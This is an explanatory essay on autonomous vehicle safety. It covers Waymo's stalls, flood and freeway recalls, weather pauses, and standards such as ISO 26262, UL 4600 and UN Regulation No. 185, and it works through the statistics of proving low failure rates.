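At a state conference in early January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it published the number of stops. At the March hearing it still declined to disclose how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, or when it would expand its capacity to respond. Its worldwide totals of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles were already public by then, but they do not show how many people could respond to cars in San Francisco.

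Waymo also told Markey that its fallback protocols and its data on how often its cars ask for help are trade secrets. The report from Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate how large a surge in requests its staff could handle.

Public records also do not show how Waymo's software computes its confidence, what level of confidence triggers a request, or how well the estimates are calibrated. Waymo writes that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, so a request does not necessarily indicate low confidence. A fixed rule, rather than measured uncertainty, may have triggered some of the requests at dark signals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether better calibration would have shortened the queue. Smith urged the company to explain what happened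 and why, including what it does not yet know.

### The car that drove into floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car continued at reduced speed. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The report describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads, where a vehicle could lose control.

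Waymo's software slowed for the possible danger, unlike the Uber software in Tempe, which had no mechanism for slowing when its labels for an object kept changing. But slowing was too weak a response to floodwater. When a shape ahead may be a child or a bin, slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the car time to get a clearer view. Cameras and lidar detect mainly the surface of floodwater, so a slower approach reveals little about its depth, and deep water can stop or carry away even a slow car.

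Suppose there is a 20% chance that the water is too deep and that driving into deep water carries a penalty of 1,000 units. Slowing carries a penalty of 1 unit and reduces the deep-water penalty by a tenth. Stopping and turning around carries a penalty of 20 units and avoids the deep-water penalty entirely.

| Response | Cost of the precaution | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on at full speed | 0 | 200 | 200 |
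| Slow down and drive on | 1 | 180 | 181 |
| Stop and turn round | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Slowing has a slightly lower expected loss than doing nothing, but about nine times that of turning round. The car needed a response that matched the hazard. A more accurate probability would not change this choice much, since turning round would still have the lowest expected loss of the three even at 3%.

The recall report gives no cause for the behaviour. Stopping in a lane where other traffic moves at 40 mph risks a rear-end collision, which may be one reason the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. That risk would justify stopping earlier and more gently, but not driving into the water.

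### Keeping cars away from likely floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain as an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. The remedy did not try to correct the cars' response to water. Because Waymo owns all the vehicles, it could apply the change to the whole fleet at once.

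This moves the decision from the car at the water's edge to the people and software that decide where the fleet may drive. They don't have to estimate the depth of a particular pool, but they need a forecast and a threshold. Let a be the chance that a trip meets impassable water, m the share of such encounters that the car handles badly, H the cost of driving into the water and C the cost of cancelling a trip. Cancelling trips is the cheaper choice when

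a × m × H > C.

Suppose driving into floodwater is as bad as cancelling 10,000 trips, and that during a flash flood warning one trip in 2,000 meets impassable water. If the car handles half of these encounters badly, the expected harm per trip equals 2.5 cancelled trips, so the company should pause service. If it handles only a tenth of them badly, the harm equals 0.5 cancelled trips, and service can continue. On a dry day, when one trip in two million might meet impassable water, even the car that handles half of them badly should keep driving. Cars that handled water better could therefore run more often in the rain. Until the company has such cars, it has to rely mainly on forecasts to decide when to pause.

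Forecasts cover wide areas, while water collects in particular dips and underpasses. Maps can exclude the places known to flood, but a blocked drain may flood a street that has never flooded before. If the forecast misses a storm, the car has to handle the water with the same software as before.

Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars drove on flooded roads again in May, a month after the interim remedy. One stopped in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights. These reports do not show whether the restrictions failed because they did not cover the streets involved or because the forecast was wrong.

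Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin after flooding incidents and forecasts of more rain. The pauses were therefore partly reactive, although the company described such pauses as "proactive decisions" in the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) issued its recall notice. In May, Waymo told Transport Topics that it was working on further software updates for flooded roads (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). It is unclear whether the company had completed the remedy by late November.

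### The storms of November 2026

Waymo had already paused its San Francisco service for a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025, five days after the blackout. Two more pauses in November 2026 show the difference between acting during a flood and acting before one.

On Wednesday 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo cars blocked traffic on flooded Oak Street in San Francisco, and the company suspended service across the city, the Peninsula and the South Bay. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported that service would resume when road conditions improved. If the cars on Oak Street stopped because of the water, that was a safer response than the one in San Antonio, but they still held up traffic, as stopped cars had in the blackout.

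The following Sunday, Waymo announced that it would pause service from 4 am on Monday 23 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited the forecast of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid nonessential travel. The pause began about a day before the tides were expected to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, described the pause as indefinite, and Lurie thanked the company for the decision.

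Waymo managed this risk proactively by pausing its service, based on weather forecasts, tide predictions and requests from the city rather than any measure of uncertainty from the cars. While it lasted, the pause kept the cars from entering floodwater or blocking flooded streets, but it also left riders without the service during Thanksgiving week. The pause does not show how the cars would have handled flooding, and a sudden blackout would come without such warning.

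### Why the freeway restriction is relevant

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, a week before the first of these storms, for reasons unrelated to weather. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that no injuries or collisions had occurred near the construction site and that it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving.

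Waymo had earlier used the same kind of interim remedy for construction zones as for floods. In May it stopped driving on all US freeways while it worked on the software. A later NHTSA recall notice described a defect that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The interim remedy was to restrict freeway driving, and the planned permanent remedy was software that detects and avoids such zones.

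Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November halt was the second of the year. Waymo's cars had thus returned to freeways and entered construction zones again, despite what the department called corrective actions and restrictions. A restriction keeps a car out of a difficult situation only while it is in force, so before lifting one, the company needs evidence that the car now handles the situation safely.

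This time Waymo also halted freeway driving in its other markets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that the state's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems. On 30 November, Rivers reported two more recalls of all 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

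## Safety standards and the evidence they require

Several industry standards describe what a manufacturer should be able to show before it puts an automated car on the road. A United Nations regulation will probably make some of this a legal requirement in many countries at the end of January 2027. Under all of these documents, the manufacturer chooses how to measure uncertainty.

### Malfunctions, design limits and machine learning

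ISO 26262, an international standard from 2011, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to 4) and how hard it would be to keep control (up to 3). A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest of four safety levels. A sudden loss of braking at speed would score 10. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ an hour, the same figure Ford's researchers adopted for integrity risk in localization. The standard would have been little help in Tempe, where no part of Uber's system malfunctioned.

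ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed. They can come from the limits of sensors and software, or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep in a car that needs supervision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes the standard as directly relevant to unfamiliar inputs and rare situations. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers machine learning in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage its training and test data, and keep checking its performance in use.

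| Document | Main subject | Uncertainty estimates | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Not required for a network's outputs | Safety incidents caused by malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards with nothing broken | One possible precaution | Search for new hazardous scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning | One possible precaution or form of evidence | Checks on the learned component |
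| UL 4600 | Safety cases | Part of the argument, where safety depends on them | Indicators tied to safety claims |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated vehicles | Method left open | Mandatory monitoring and reporting |

### Safety cases

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard whose principal author was Philip Koopman, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

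Suppose a manufacturer claims that its delivery van will hit a pedestrian less than once in 10 million hours on mapped streets. That claim depends on smaller ones, for example that the van slows whenever a shape might be a person. Evidence that it does so would include calibration results from both day and night. If a reviewer finds that all the calibration images came from daytime, the argument has a gap, and the manufacturer has to collect more data or keep the van off the road at night.

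In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) list uncertainty quantification among the measures suited to judging a learned component. They suggest judging the whole system by how well it completes its missions. They warn that accuracy on a test set can lead to overconfidence.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are used to check the claims in the safety case against data from operation. If the van's maker claims that its error circles contain 95% of pedestrians' positions, the indicator is the percentage of observed positions that fall inside them. If that percentage drops to 90% over many encounters, the claim is wrong, even if the van has hit nobody. An independent assessor reviews the argument because the people who write a safety case usually want the product approved.

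### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the forum passed identical rules in two votes, under two treaties with different members.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the older treaty, from 1958. Manufacturers will be able to sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start within about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives members six months to object. The regulation is therefore still legally a draft. It takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object. That seems unlikely, since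 more than half of the members voted, all in favour. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the text is UN document WP.29/2026/137 with amendments from June, and it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheelers.

The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 treaty. The matching rules under the 1998 treaty, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, do not bind a country until it writes them into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a member should start that process but may give notice that it cannot adopt the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU.

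Under the UN rules, an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests and a recorder in each vehicle, and it must monitor and report on performance after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case its "center of gravity". The case must show that residual risk, the risk left after all precautions, is below the level that counts as unreasonable. The draft guidance treats the competent driver as a general concept and expects each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, so two manufacturers could use different figures. The forum plans to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

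The requirement for credible tests also applies to simulation. In a case study in Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, researchers checked a robot arm for capturing space debris against 20 requirements, and some that seemed satisfied in simulation proved doubtful on the physical hardware. The workshop report describes the assurance of autonomous systems in general as an unresolved problem.

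In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes the regulation as technology neutral. A manufacturer may use uncertainty estimates as evidence or rely on other methods. However, China submitted papers to the UN's working groups in March 2026 on the uncertainty of object detectors and on measuring risk while a car is driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

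A second phase of UN work is due to produce proposals by January 2029. Its agenda includes metrics that give early warning of harm. Britain has also suggested rules for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive, which was the problem during San Francisco's blackout.

### Finding unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

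| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist in daylight, whom the car reliably avoids | Fog that hides the road |
| Unknown | An odd-looking trailer that nobody has tested but the car handles well | A polished tanker that reflects the road and looks like open space |

Developers test the known hazards and either fix them or exclude them from the operational design domain. They also search for unknown hazards until the residual risk from both known and unknown hazards meets a target they have set. Searching for unknown hazards would not have been enough to prevent Uber's Tempe crash, because pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were a known hazard.

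Uncertainty records from operation can reveal some of the unknown hazards:

1. The car saves its sensor data when an ensemble disagrees, a label keeps changing or a person leaves the circle around a predicted position.
2. Engineers group similar recordings and set aside those with a familiar explanation.
3. They replay the others in simulation at different speeds and in different weather.
4. If a variation leads to a collision, they add the scenario to the known hazards and correct the software or restrict where the car drives.

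For example, a car might pass the tanker safely at 30 km/h while its ensemble's distance estimates differ. If it brakes too late in a replay at 60 km/h, engineers will have found the hazard without a crash.

Engineers can also use the records to estimate roughly how much remains undiscovered. Suppose they sort 2,000 recordings into types and find 40 types with only one recording each. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next recording will be of a new type at about 40/2,000, or 2%.

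This estimate covers only situations in which the car flagged uncertainty, so it leaves out pedestrians the detector missed. Developers need other ways to find these errors. When a car first detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, software can search earlier frames to see whether the person was already visible at 50 metres. People can also review random samples of apparently uneventful driving.

### The rule of three

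Even a thorough search leaves the question of how often the remaining hazards cause harm. Suppose harmful failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. From the reliability formula, the chance of no failures in n hours is exp(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate at about 3/n after n hours without a failure, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The table applies the rule to a fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's, with each car driving 12 hours a day.

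| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Vehicle-years of continuous driving | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 | About half a day |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 8 weeks |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 15 years |

Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 474 million hours with one. The operating conditions must also resemble future use, because a failure-free record on dry streets does not bound the failure rate on flooded ones.

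Unknown hazards usually account for most of the total risk. Suppose developers calculate that known hazards together cause harm at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the fleet has driven 3 million hours without harm from an unknown one. The bound for unknown hazards is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 250 times the risk from known ones. More analysis of a known hazard such as fog would barely change the total that the developers can demonstrate.

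### What a software change does to the evidence

The rule holds only if the system stays the same. If a company updates its driving software every six weeks, the fleet in the table drives about 2.3 million hours with each version. A perfect record with one version would give a bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, about 130 times a target of 10⁻⁸.

Test hours driven before a software update are still useful evidence if the company can show that the update did not make the car less safe. This is easier for a corrected map than for a retrained neural network, in which nearly every weight may change. The company can run old recordings through the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, but the recordings don't include the new situations a car meets when it drives differently, or how people react to it. Retraining can also make the old uncertainty estimates invalid, because an error radius calculated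 from one network's errors may not hold for another network.

Model updates are also a problem for regulators, because the hours of evidence gathered on the old model no longer count for the new one. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a manufacturer develops and changes its AI instead of requiring a new approval for each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That could make updates faster to approve, but the audit cannot replace hours of evidence about how the new model performs.

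### Estimating rare harm from frequent warnings

Some researchers and regulators therefore propose using leading indicators, which are frequent warning signs such as near misses, sudden braking or moments of high uncertainty. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators. The estimate would be

rate of harm = rate of warnings × chance that a warning ends in harm + rate of harm without a warning.

Suppose a fleet has one near miss per 2,000 hours. After a million hours it has recorded about 500, enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 9%. If one near miss in 50,000 ends in a serious crash, and serious crashes never occur without a near miss, the rate of serious crashes is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

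The weak point is the assumed ratio of one serious crash per 50,000 near misses. By the rule of three, confirming it from the fleet's own record requires 150,000 near misses without a serious crash. At one near miss per 2,000 hours, that takes 300 million hours, as long as testing the crash rate directly. Using near misses as warnings therefore saves time only if the ratio comes from another source, such as simulation, older crash data or a trend.

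Collision rates can be estimated by extrapolating from how close near misses were. If a car passes within 1 metre of a pedestrian 1,000 times in a million hours and within half a metre 100 times, the count falls tenfold with each half metre, which suggests about ten contacts over the same period. This assumes that contacts follow the same pattern as near misses, which may not be true if most contacts happen because the car never detects the pedestrian and so makes no attempt to keep its distance.

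The link between high-uncertainty events and crashes can also change with the software. A better-calibrated detector may report more uncertainty at night, producing more warnings but fewer crashes because the car slows down. If regulators judged manufacturers by the number of high-uncertainty events, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to make the software report less uncertainty.

### Evidence on the link

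In October 2026, the European Commission tested two warning signs of a crash for the UN working group: distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision. It used SHRP2, a collection of recordings of American volunteers driving their own cars, which includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. AUC is the ranking measure called AUROC in the robot studies.

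These results show that the signs are related to crashes, which is a necessary first step. However, cars are close together just before most collisions, so part of the relationship may be automatic, depending on how long before the crash the measurements were taken. The drivers were also human, and many crashes in SHRP2 were minor, such as a tyre striking a kerb.

A model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms. At one threshold, it might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches of driving. If one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash, only about one in 25,000 flagged stretches will contain one.

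The test also compares individual moments, so it does not establish whether a fleet or software version with half as many warnings has about half as many serious crashes. A regulator would need to know this to assess a safety case. The Commission did not test uncertainty estimates either. In the studies described earlier, high uncertainty often accompanied larger errors, but none of the studies linked it to injuries on real roads. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to more datasets and field data.

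### What a crash record leaves out

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Enough driving with few serious crashes would be good evidence that a fleet is safe under the conditions in which it drove. But the record could look just as good if the fleet's uncertainty monitors did nothing useful, because it reflects the whole operation. The fleet has no drunk or texting drivers, and low speeds, good maps or pausing service before storms may also prevent crashes.

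To isolate the monitor's contribution, a company would have to compare similar cars with and without it. Suppose the monitor halves the crash rate, from two per million hours to one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 24 million hours from each group. If it split the fleet in the table in half, collecting those hours would take about 2.4 years. Throughout that time, the company would have to leave the software unchanged, and half the cars would drive without a monitor that it believes prevents crashes.

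Replaying real slowdowns in simulation avoids that danger. If a fleet slowed down 10,000 times because of uncertainty, engineers could replay each case without the slowdown and count the collisions. Twelve simulated collisions would suggest that the monitor prevented about 12 real ones, though the number depends on how the simulated pedestrians react to a faster car. The replays also omit cases where the monitor should have slowed the car but did not.
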